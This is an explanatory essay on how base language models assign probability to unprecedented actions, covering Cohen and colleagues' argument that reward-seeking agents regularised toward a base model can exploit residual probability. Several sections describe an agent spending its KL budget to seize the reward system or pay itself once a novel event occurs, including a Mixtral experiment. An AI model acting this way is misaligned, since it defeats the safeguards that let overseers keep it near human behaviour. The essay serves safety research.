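# How pretrained language models assign probability to actions in situations no human has faced

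## What it means for a pretrained model to find an action likely

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of mostly human writing. Given any opening text, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, even when the text describes a situation that is absent from its training data. Because people wrote most of that data, the probabilities look like a forecast of what people would do, and several AI safety proposals use them that way. These proposals assume that humans would probably accept actions the model assigns high probability, and they keep a more capable system close to those actions.

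*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed argument against this practice. The argument is that a careful predictor with no data about some kind of situation cannot rule out much, and a system trained with rewards, as in reinforcement learning (RL), can get reward by exploiting whatever the predictor has not ruled out. To judge this argument, we need to be clear about what the predictor's probabilities refer to.

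### From the next token to a whole text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has only been pretrained a *base model*. Later training phases turn base models into chat assistants, or into agents that pursue a reward.

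The last step of the network converts the raw score for each token in the vocabulary into a positive number, and these numbers add up to one. So no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero. The model also has no output that means "no information", and it gives a complete distribution for a page of gibberish just as it does for a page of Dickens.

The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule of probability. If h is the text so far and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens that follow it, then

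P(x₁ … xₙ | h) = P(x₁ | h) × P(x₂ | h, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | h, x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

Suppose a transcript shows an administrator complaining about a full disk. The model gives "Delete" a probability of 0.02 as the next token, "the" 0.5 after "Delete", and "logs" 0.1 after that. The text "Delete the logs" then has probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001. Long texts have tiny probabilities whatever they contain. Even if each token has probability 0.5, a text of a hundred tokens has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. A long text's low probability therefore means little by itself, and it is more useful to compare the probabilities of different texts or sets of texts.

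### From texts to actions

A text predictor becomes an agent when a program carries out part of what it writes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a typical arrangement. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household, the model receives its five most recent observations and actions and a list of the actions available to it. The program executes the last passage in the model's response that the model has marked as an action. The response may include any amount of other text.

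A *policy* is anything that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *EnvRL* (2026) writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the whole history h of observations and actions so far. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), the program samples a completion from the language model and derives the action from it. Different completions, such as "Delete the logs" and "Erase the logs", can lead to the same action, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would carry it out.

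A base model can play the Assistant without further training. Marks and colleagues describe the traditional method, in which the model is given an unfinished dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and writes the Assistant's next turn. One early version began the prompt with fourteen other conversations in which the Assistant was helpful, which made a helpful reply the most probable continuation. The model is still only predicting text. Its probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, so fourteen different conversations would have produced different probabilities.

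A base model "finds an action likely" when it assigns a high combined probability to the continuations in which the action occurs, given the text so far. The phrase does not imply that the model holds a belief or approves of the action.

To set up the safety problem, Cohen and colleagues picture one long sequence of alternating actions and observations. A *trusted policy*, such as randomly sampled humans, chose the actions in the early part, and the base model predicts how the sequence continues. This setup assumes only that humans avoid the particular bad outcomes in question, such as seizing control of the system that hands out rewards, not that they behave well in general.

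### KL divergence

Safety schemes that tie an agent to a base model need a measure of how far the agent has strayed. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an agent with policy π and a base model with policy β it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / β(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions. In words, it is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken over what the agent does. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

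If the base model in the full-disk example gives a total probability of 0.01 to deleting the logs and 0.99 to leaving them alone, an agent that always deletes them has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. An agent that deletes them half the time has a divergence of about 1.6 nats. Making an event of probability p certain takes a divergence of −ln p nats, so 10 nats are enough for an event to which the base model gives one chance in 22,026. Over an episode of many steps, the expected divergences of the steps add up, and a cap on the total is called a *KL budget*.

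KL divergence depends heavily on the order of the two policies. Suppose humans in this situation would never delete the logs. Then KL(human‖base) is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, so by that measure the base model is a nearly perfect imitator. But KL(base‖human) is infinite, because the base model sometimes deletes them. Cohen and colleagues point out that imitation can be relied on only to make KL(human‖base) small. They also prove that KL(agent‖base) and KL(human‖base) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(agent‖human) is infinite. In this example, an agent that copies the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans, because it deletes the logs one time in a hundred.

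### Three kinds of novelty

A situation counts as new here only if it is of a new *kind*, since no two histories match word for word. Cohen and colleagues make this precise by defining an event as a set of possible histories and calling it unprecedented until one of those histories occurs. Their example is the set of histories after which the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The definition suits their mathematics, but it groups together cases that differ in what they require of a model trained on human text.

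Some situations are new combinations of familiar parts. Marks and colleagues mention the question "What is 347 × 28?" Perhaps no document contains a worked solution, but many contain long multiplication, and a model that has learned the procedure can continue the solution to 9,716. An action can be new in the same way. A customer may be the first ever to request a refund for a piano delivered to the wrong houseboat, but the clerk's likely reply is still fairly easy to predict.

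Other situations are new, but a person could still face them. Cohen and colleagues cite the developers of self-driving cars, who keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A human driver in these conditions would do something, so the question of what people would do has an answer, even though it isn't in the data yet. Researchers could find it, for example by testing a few hundred volunteers in a driving simulator.

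An AI system asked to design its successor is in a situation that no person could be in, and this already happens. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the time.

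Much of that work is familiar, because human engineers have written training code for years and a base model has read a lot of it. But the worker's position is unfamiliar. No human engineer has built their own replacement, with a chance to shape what it values, while thousands of copies of that engineer worked alongside. In the document that sets out Claude's intended character, Anthropic notes that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as several instances at once, and that its training data is unlikely, in some ways, to reflect the kind of entity each new model is. So the question "What would a human do here?" has no answer until we specify which human we mean. It could be a human told to imagine being an AI, or a human engineer with the same task but none of the same stakes, and these two might act quite differently.

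The boundaries are blurry and change over time. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Reports of this work, and text the AI systems themselves produced, will presumably enter the training data of later models. That data will then include some record of AI systems in this position, but still none of a human in it.

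A situation can also be missing from the training data although people have been in it many times. Hostage negotiations are familiar to negotiators, but if the transcripts stay in police archives, a negotiation may be an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike anything the model trained on. An *unprecedented situation* is of a kind that appears nowhere in the record of human behaviour the model learned from. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes novelty from the agent's side as Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for ignorance about conditions for which the agent has no learned model, as distinct from a gamble at known odds. A base model's output does not show this difference, because it can give an action a probability of 0.01 whether the model learned from ten thousand similar cases or from none.

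### From "likely" to "acceptable"

The inference behind the safety schemes has three statements in it:

1. The base model gives the action a high probability in this situation.
2. A human in this situation might well take the action.
3. Humans would accept the action.

Getting from (1) to (2) requires the model's probabilities to track human behaviour beyond the cases in its data. How well this can be checked depends on the kind of novelty. A few clerks would settle the houseboat refund case, and the simulator would settle the strange road case. There are no humans to compare with the AI working on its successor, so in that case (2) isn't clearly true or false until someone decides what it means.

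The step from (2) to (3) is about people rather than models. There is a decent reason to give common human behaviour some trust, even though people often lie and cut corners in ways their employers would not accept. *When to use quantilization* explains it with the example of a teacher who specifies what an AI system should be rewarded for. The teacher may forget to penalise some exotic failure, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. If so, an action that humans take frequently is either tolerable or already penalised. This reasoning does not apply to an action that the model treats as frequent but that humans do not in fact take often.

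The schemes also assume that actions the base model rates as improbable will stay rare when a more capable agent acts under its influence. MIRI's *New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the work of its researcher Jessica Taylor, applies this assumption to an AI system with an incentive to seize resources. If the seizure is "bizarre" under a distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them, an agent that draws on that distribution is less likely to attempt it. This requires the model to actually assign the seizure a low probability, in a situation where no human has had the opportunity, and that probability has to stay low once a search begins to favour high-scoring actions.

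Four schemes lean on these inferences, in somewhat different ways:

- A KL penalty subtracts from an agent's reward an amount proportional to its KL divergence from a base model or some other reference model; *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still tunes such a term during safety training.
- A quantilizer, Taylor's proposal, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, for instance the top 1%, where a maximiser would take the single best action.
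- Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score.
- A likelihood filter blocks any action whose probability under the model falls below a threshold, or refers it to a person. A near relative is *Safety Instincts* (2025), which trains a model to give answers in which it is confident, on the theory that confidence signals safety, though it consults no separate base model.

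The filter uses the inference from (1) to (3) in its simplest form, since it allows any action that is likely enough. The other three add a score meant to pull the agent away from typical behaviour. They depend mostly on the low probabilities, because the base model is supposed to make the actions that the designers fear most unlikely.

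## What an ideal Bayesian predictor does when something happens for the first time

A base model might give probability to things no human would do because it is a poor predictor, or because its data don't settle what a human would do. In the second case, better training would not help. To study that case on its own, theorists replace the neural network with an idealised predictor that starts with a very long list of explanations, gives each a weight, and updates the weights by the rules of probability. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about a predictor of this kind.

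### Bayesian mixtures

A Bayesian predictor begins with a list of models. Each model ν assigns a probability ν(x) to every possible sequence x, and it has a *prior weight* w(ν), which is the predictor's degree of belief in that model before any data arrive. The weights add up to one. The *Bayesian mixture*, usually written ξ, is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

After a history h, each model has a *posterior weight*

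w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h),

and the mixture's probability for the next action a is the average of the models' probabilities under these new weights, ξ(a | h) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(a | h). A model therefore gains weight when it gave the data a higher probability than the average did. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with poker. Each hand the opponent might hold is a model, and a player's chance of winning is the average over those hands, weighted by how plausible each one is after the betting so far.

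The mixture's probability is never lower than any one model's probability multiplied by that model's prior weight, because the average contains that term and no term is negative. This property, called dominance, implies that if the true source μ is on the list, the expected squared distance between the mixture's predictions and μ's, summed over all future time, is at most ln(1/w(μ)). This bound is finite and does not depend on how long the predictor runs. The mixture therefore predicts very well overall, but the bound does not determine *when* the errors occur.

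### A toy case with two models

Suppose the list contains just two models of a human system administrator. According to H, she is always careful. According to H′, she behaves exactly as in H until an event E first happens, and from then on she takes an action X that H rules out. For example, E might be her first access to the system that pays out rewards, and X might be paying them to herself. H′ is more complicated than H, so the predictor initially gives it 1/1024 of H's weight.

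The ratio of the weights is still 1/1024 after a million ordinary observations, because H and H′ give each one the same probability and Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. When E first happens, the mixture gives X a probability of 1/1025, or about 0.1%. An agent that makes X certain uses ln 1025, or about 6.9 nats, which is well within a KL budget of 10 nats.

The predictor has made no mistake here, since a million days without E contain no information about what she does after E, and its accuracy guarantee still holds. Suppose H is true and fixes her behaviour completely. The *Treatise* gives a simpler bound for such deterministic cases. The probability that the mixture gives to wrong continuations, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w(H)), which here is ln(1025/1024), or about 0.000976. The error at the first E is 1/1025, which is also about 0.000976. Nearly all the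 error that the bound allows therefore falls on one moment, and a reward-seeking agent can choose that moment to act.

What happens next matters as much as the 0.1%. If the administrator declines to do X, the weight of H′ drops to zero at once. But if an agent in her place does X, and the base model reads the transcript as though she had written it, then H drops to zero instead. From then on the mixture expects X. The agent can repeat it for a thousand steps at no further cost, so the 6.9 nats are a one-time price. (An agent that Cohen and colleagues trained against the language model Mixtral spent its budget in much this way.)

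H′ resembles the hypothesis in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists as an open problem. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. Every green emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Most people would strongly prefer the green hypothesis, and the toy predictor likewise favors H over H′ by 1,024 to one.

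Removing H′ from the list would give it a prior of exactly zero, and a model with a zero prior can never gain weight, whatever happens. *Open Problems* describes a well-known case in which a predictor starts with a uniform distribution over the fraction of ravens that are black. This gives "all ravens are black" a prior of zero, and no number of black ravens can change that. People do sometimes act differently when circumstances change. A clerk who has been honest for thirty years may steal from the safe on the first night the alarm is broken, and a predictor without any model like H′ could not learn from seeing it happen.

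### Solomonoff induction

The ratio of 1/1024 was arbitrary. In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set such numbers, and his scheme, *Solomonoff induction*, is the ideal predictor in the theorem. Its models are all computer programs of a certain form. In the version Cohen and colleagues use, each program receives the history so far and an endless supply of random coin flips, then outputs the next symbol. Because the flips are random, each program defines a probability distribution over the next symbol. Some programs run forever on some inputs without outputting anything, so their probabilities can add up to less than one.

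A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. No complete program in the language must be the beginning of another, so that the weights sum to at most one. In these terms, H′ in the toy case is a program ten bits longer than H.

The *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The *Treatise* compares a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while a program for the random number has to contain the number. For an event E, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that reads a history and decides whether E has happened.

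Description length also keeps trivial novelty from affecting predictions much. "The transcript contains exactly these two hundred words" may describe something unprecedented, but specifying it takes a long program, so models that predict a change at that point have very little weight. An event with a short description is new in a more important sense. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* measures novelty by stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads a history from the start and halts at exactly the present moment. Each moment also has a stopping probability, the chance that a randomly chosen program halts there. These probabilities add up to at most one over an entire history, so highly novel moments, which have high stopping probabilities, are scarce however long the predictor runs. For example, at most 1,024 moments can have a stopping probability of 1/1024 or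 higher.

### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues generalises the toy case to any goal, written as a program U that scores histories, and any event E that has just happened for the first time. It shows that some policy does nearly as well on U as any policy could, and that this policy's KL divergence from the Solomonoff mixture is below a bound that depends mainly on how long U and E take to describe. The mixture predicts the human's actions, and the agent also uses it to predict how the world will respond.

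The proof first needs a program for the near-optimal policy. Let v be a target slightly below the best expected score available. The program searches through policies, computing better and better lower bounds on each one's expected score, until it finds a policy whose bound exceeds v. It then follows this policy, called π*. The program can only approximate scores multiplied by ξ(h), the probability the mixture gave to the history so far, so the target is written into it as the number vξ(h).

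Next comes the splice. Take any program s on the list, whatever its account of the human, and build a new program s′ that runs s until E happens and π* afterwards. Its text consists of s, a test for E, the goal U, the target number, and some connecting code. If d is a constant that covers the connecting code, then the new program is longer than s by less than

C = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d bits.

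The same d works for every s, every U and every E, so the prior weight of s′ is more than 2^−C times the weight of s. The two programs gave identical probabilities to everything before E, so the ratio of their weights is unchanged when E first happens, as the ratio of 1/1024 was in the toy case.

Every program on the list has a splice of this kind. The posterior weights of the originals add up to one, so the weights of the splices add up to more than 2^−C. And all of the splices now predict that the human will follow π*. For every sequence a of future actions, therefore,

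ξ(a | h) > 2^−C π*(a | h).

This is the floor that gives the theorem its force. It keeps the log ratio ln[π*(a | h)/ξ(a | h)] below C ln 2 for every sequence, and therefore on average too, so

KL(π*‖ξ) < C ln 2 ≈ 0.69 C nats,

or simply C bits. The 2024 preprint has C divided by log 2 instead. With natural logarithms that is still a valid bound, but it is about twice as loose as the proof allows.

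The bound does not depend on the episode's length, except that U may have to specify when the episode ends. If C is 100 bits, the agent needs at most 69 nats, whether it goes on to act for ten steps or ten million. Over ten million steps, 69 nats average about 0.000007 nats per step, so an overseer who watched only the average divergence per step would see almost no divergence.

### Why simple behaviours gain most

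The second half of the splice can be any program, not just a reward-maximiser. If a program of k bits produces some behaviour, splicing it in after E gives that behaviour a probability floor of roughly 2^−(k + K(E) + d). A behaviour that takes 30 bits to describe therefore has a floor 2¹⁰⁰ times higher than one that takes 130. For example, "repeat the same word forever" has a higher floor than any particular elaborate, eccentric behaviour, although no human is likely to do either.

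Maximising a goal is simple in a less obvious way, because the instruction "find the actions that score highest on U" is short whenever U is short, even if the actions themselves are intricate. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine perfect play, though no one could write out perfect play in full. Description length doesn't include the computing time needed to get from the rules to the moves. So the mixture gives some weight to the possibility that a person turns into a superhuman planner after E, even though no such person appears in its data.

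This depends on U being short. If U is a learned reward model with billions of parameters, writing it out may take billions of bits, which would make the theorem's bound useless. The agent may still find a simple behaviour that happens to score well. In the Mixtral experiment the behaviour was simple, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that optimality was not the reason, so that step of their argument remains untested.

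### More data and repeated events

No amount of history before E can separate a program from its splice. But data still matter, because every event that occurs stops being unprecedented. Suppose the predictor observes ten thousand clerks get access to a payment system and take nothing. The programs that switch to theft at the first such access lose their weight. The splices that survive must describe a narrower exception, such as access during a power cut, which takes more bits. One might hope that, with enough varied data, everything still unprecedented would take so many bits to describe that the floor would be negligible.

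Proposition 2 of the same paper rules this out for the ideal predictor. At any time, some events have not yet occurred but will later. The proposition shows that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than every computable function of time that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses the event "the history has reached length T", which happens for the first time at step T and takes about as many bits to describe as the number T. However many steps have passed, some later step has a number with a short description. After step one billion, for example, there are still step ten billion and step 10¹⁰⁰. An agent that can wait can imitate the base model until such a step, which uses none of its budget, and then use the whole budget.

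The phrase "at some later time" matters in this proposition because the next very simple number may be extremely far away, and an agent whose episode ends tomorrow can't wait for step 10¹⁰⁰. The agent may not need to wait, because the present step is itself an event of this kind. *Golden Handcuffs* gives an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe a number n, which is about log n + 2 log log(n+1) plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2. At step one trillion this is roughly 50 bits, or 35 nats. The simplest available novelty therefore takes more bits to describe as data accumulates, but the number of bits grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

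The term K(vξ(h)) also changes with the history, but it too can stay small. The agent needs only a near-optimal score, so it can round the target to a few leading digits and an exponent. If the observations in the history had a combined probability of one in 2 to the power of a trillion, writing the exponent would again take about 50 bits.

Even after E has happened and the human has behaved well, the predictor still gives X some probability the next time E happens, because a splice can count occurrences of E. A program that changes course at the nth occurrence needs about K(E) + K(n) bits, so by the formula in *Golden Handcuffs*, the guaranteed floor on the probability of X shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(n log² n). After a thousand good outcomes, the floor is lower by a factor of around 100,000. That is a big improvement if the worry is that the base model will do X by chance, but an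 agent with a KL budget needs only about 11.5 more nats to do X.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that, with probability one, the models carrying most of the posterior weight eventually agree with the truth about the entire future, but their result gives no rate of convergence. For a Solomonoff prior, as *Golden Handcuffs* explains, confidence that something will *never* happen can converge more slowly than any computable function, while confidence that it won't happen in the next few steps usually recovers much earlier. This earlier recovery is less reassuring for an agent that runs for a long time and needs only one opportunity.

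### How much of this applies to a real predictor

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can work out in finite time what all programs would eventually output. This is probably not the most serious objection to the theorem. Cohen and colleagues show that a computable procedure can approximate the mixture ever more closely, and they regularise the agent to such an approximation. More importantly, the splice needs only a list that includes a spliced version of each model, with a prior weight that isn't too small, rather than a list of all programs. The toy case used a list of two. Cohen and Hutter use restricted lists, chosen to cover events within a given class of computational difficulty. Their agent uses the same doubt to avoid causing such an event for the first time, by planning for the worst case among its leading models. The computation is still far too slow to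 be practical.

The size of C is a bigger problem. Theorem 1 proves that the constant d exists but doesn't give its size. The connecting code has to include a search over policies and a way to compute the mixture. If this took 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of ordinary text, the bound would be 693 nats and the floor about one in 10³⁰¹. The agents in the Mixtral experiment had budgets of 10 or 20 nats, and 20 nats is only 29 bits, or less than four characters. At budgets this small, the theorem alone guarantees the agent nothing, so anything that goes wrong must happen because the base model gives odd behaviour far more probability than the proven minimum.

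It might well do so. The proof sums over only one family of programs and leaves out all the others that lead to similar behaviour. It also requires every splice to describe E and U from scratch. The *Treatise* defines a conditional version of description length, in which a program can use information it already has, and this seems closer to the situation of a model that predicts human text. Such a model must already represent money, passwords and ruthless people in some form, so "from now on she acts like a ruthless person" might take only a short addition, though how short is an empirical question.

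The answer also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts description lengths by a constant, which theorists usually disregard because enough data will outweigh it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the constant can't be disregarded for AIXI, an ideal reward-maximising agent built on the same kind of mixture, because an unlucky or adversarial choice of language can make it misbehave drastically. An imitator has a related problem when E first occurs, because it has no data about E to outweigh the constant. H′ would start with a much lower probability in a language with a short word for "careful human" and only long expressions for "until" than in a language with the opposite features.

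Perhaps the best objection is that a predictor with strong knowledge of human nature would start H′ far below 1/1024. People have stable characters. Someone who has been careful for thirty years rarely becomes a single-minded optimiser when she gets a new password, and a sensible prior might put the odds at one in a trillion. This objection would be decisive for ordinary sampling from the base model. It is weaker for an optimising agent, because the KL divergence from the base model needed to make an action likely grows only with the logarithm of the odds against it. Making a one-in-a-trillion action certain takes 27.6 nats, and a limit of 20 nats still lets the agent take it about three times in four. The predictor would also need evidence to justify such a strong prior. There is plenty of evidence about how people behave when they get access to money, but much less about anything resembling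 an AI system that designs its successor.

A reader of Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong raised a different doubt, that a system that can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it as well. Another reader answered that reward may generalise further than behaviour does. For example, curing malaria deserves a reward even if some of the steps are things the person giving the reward would never have done. Theorem 1 builds in this asymmetry, because U is a fixed program that scores every history, familiar or not, while the predictor has to infer the human's behaviour from examples. The doubt is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model, which may generalise to the new situation as poorly as the imitator does.

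Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that the algorithm is unrealistic. They reply that Solomonoff induction is just a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to be wary of machine learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects the problem to disappear once base models are good enough, but it doesn't show that present models have it. *Golden Handcuffs* cites research suggesting that deep neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction. If that is right, they should share its preference for simple explanations. But a network doesn't keep a list of programs with a weight for each, and a preference for simple explanations could just as well lead it to settle on H and drop H′.

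## What next-token training leaves undecided about rare and unseen actions

If E never happens in the training data, the data fit H, the administrator who is always careful, and H′, who changes after E, equally well. A network could learn to predict either one, or a blend, with the same training loss. To see how much training does determine, we need to know how much different kinds of error increase the loss.

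### What cross-entropy rewards

Pretraining minimises the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of −ln P over the training text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with P = 0.5 contributes 0.69 nats, and one with P = 0.001 contributes 6.9. If a model gave a token zero probability and the token then appeared, the loss would be infinite.

Giving a small probability ε to an action that never happens raises the model's loss only slightly. It leaves 1 − ε for everything else, so the loss rises by −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε. Over 1,000 decisions, a probability of 0.001 for an action that nobody takes adds about 1 nat to the total loss, whereas a probability of one in a billion for an action that somebody takes once adds 20.7 nats.

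The best size for ε depends on the evidence. Suppose the data leave a 1% chance that people in some situation always do X, and a 99% chance that they never do. The forecast with the lowest expected loss then gives X a probability of 0.01. In general, the best forecast under this loss is the Bayesian mixture, so a good forecaster gives a little probability to things that may never happen.

Cross-entropy equals the unpredictability of human text, which training can't change, plus KL(human‖base). Training therefore directly reduces only this divergence, and not KL(base‖human).

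The training loss averages over only the contexts that occur in the data. If f(h) is the frequency of context h, the loss is the sum over all contexts of f(h) times the expected loss at h. When f(h) is zero, that term is zero whatever the model predicts. The model still makes a prediction for such a context, because the same weights compute its output for every context. Training on contexts in the data changes these other predictions as a side effect. Almost any context longer than a few sentences is new, so a model's predictions constantly depend on this side effect. Developers check it by measuring the loss on held-out documents. But those documents come from the same sources as the training data, so the check covers an unusual refund request involving a piano and a houseboat much better than it covers an AI system designing its successor.

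### What the output layer can express

To produce its probabilities, a typical network first computes a score zᵢ for each token i, by multiplying a vector that represents the context with a vector that represents the token. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The guarantee that no token gets a probability of zero is weak, because a token whose score is 13.8 below the highest one has a probability of at most one in a million. If each of the three tokens in "Delete the logs" had a probability of one in a million, an agent would need 41 nats to make the whole text certain, far more than a budget of 10 or 20. But often only the first token is that improbable. If "Delete" has a probability of one in a million and the other two tokens keep their earlier probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the agent needs only 16.8 nats. A budget of 20 nats can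 therefore be enough to make an unlikely action certain when the model gives much higher probabilities to the tokens that follow the first one.

The softmax can also limit how probable a token can become. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) examines tokens whose vectors lie inside the region spanned by the other tokens' vectors. Such a vector is a weighted average of others, so the token's score is the same weighted average of their scores, ignoring a small fixed adjustment for each token. At least one other token must then score as high or higher in every context, so the inner token's probability can never exceed one half. In a small LSTM, an older type of network, with 50-dimensional vectors, the 500 inner words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.004%, compared with 44% for the 500 outer words chosen the same way. In a stronger model with 200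 dimensions, the figures were 40% and 97%. Current models use thousands of dimensions, so the limit probably matters much less for them. It also matters less for actions, because a model can assign high probability to another word for the same action, such as "Erase" instead of "Delete".

### An artificial language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check whether a model gives rare sentences too much or too little probability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by making an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 network, an early Transformer language model, on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated whatever it generated as the language, which let them compute the exact probability of any sentence in it. They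 then trained new networks (GPT-2 networks of three sizes and an LSTM) on samples of this language and compared the networks' estimates with the true values.

After training on one million sequences, the learners underestimated the probabilities of most of 500,000 new test sequences, with larger errors for rarer ones. After about five passes through the data, the medium-sized GPT-2 learner estimated the probabilities of its training sequences almost perfectly, but its error on new sequences never came close to zero. LeBrun and colleagues then trained the LSTM and the two larger GPT-2 learners on 30 million sequences each. The error fell at first and then levelled off. Learners that started from GPT-2's published weights, which were already trained on a great deal of real text, showed the same pattern.

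Some underestimation was bound to appear, because the log ratio of the model's probability to the true one, averaged over sequences drawn from the true language, is −KL(true‖model), which is negative for every imperfect learner. We learn more from the fact that the error grew with rarity and that more data stopped helping, and from where the missing probability went.

LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by applying up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, each of which swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a token. The medium GPT-2 learner trained on 30 million sequences gave lightly edited text about the right probability, but gave too much to heavily edited text and to strings of random tokens. The underestimation was worse when the language was more predictable, which is consistent with these learners spreading probability too evenly.

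If the same holds for actions, a base model gives too little probability to unusual things that people do, and a likelihood filter would wrongly block some of them. The implication for harmful actions is less clear. The overestimated texts were mostly jumbled words, and a garbled command usually does nothing. A model can also overestimate a string's probability by a factor of a million and still almost never produce it. The experiment did not include coherent, purposeful text that no human would write, which is what designers of safety schemes fear most.

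The learners were also very small by current standards, so their plateau may not carry over to today's models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a coarser check on a much larger model, reproducing OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gave a 30% probability were right about 30% of the time. This is good evidence about choices between four listed options, but weak evidence about the millions of unlisted ones.

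### When a model cannot tell situations apart

A model can also misplace a lot of probability in situations that are common in its data. Suppose a server fails in ten equally common ways, and each needs its own repair command. Whatever the failure, administrators run the correct command 80% of the time and restart the server the other 20%. Suppose also that a model has learned all eleven actions but can't tell the ten failures apart. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) work out what such a model should predict.

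Let p be the frequency of the easy action (here the restart) and n the number of situations the model confuses. The model has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Its average loss is

−p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ).

The probabilities must add up to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't reduce the loss, so the ratio of each action's overall frequency to its predicted probability must be the same for all actions:

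p/q₀ = (1 − p)/(n qᵢ).

The frequencies and the probabilities each add up to 1, so this common ratio is 1. Therefore q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n, which is Proposition 3.1 of the paper. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, the restart keeps its probability of 0.2 while each repair command gets 0.08. The restart is the model's most likely action, although people choose the correct repair four times as often. The restart ranks first whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 4 in this example.

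The same numbers are a problem for schemes that rely on the model's low probabilities. Nine of the ten commands are wrong for any given failure, so the model gives a total probability of 0.72, or 0.08 each, to commands that no administrator runs in that situation. A filter that blocks actions below 5% would let all nine through, and an agent could make any one of them certain with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats from the model. These probabilities are far above the floor that Theorem 1 guarantees for an ideal predictor, and they arise without any unprecedented event. But a model that learned to distinguish the failures would not make this error. The confusion can even be harmless if the easy action is safe, such as calling a colleague.

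Pipis and colleagues use the proposition to explain why reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often get stuck repeating themselves. Restating a known fact is easy, while the next step of a proof is hard to pick out from many plausible alternatives. A model that always chooses the most likely continuation can then restate the fact forever.

They tested the idea on a puzzle in which a path leads from a start point to a junction with several branches, only one of which leads to the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't identify the right one of five branches should give each of them 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back. A Transformer with about 85 million parameters shuttled between the start and the junction when it always took its most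 likely step. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, the model learned to identify the right one and the looping essentially disappeared.

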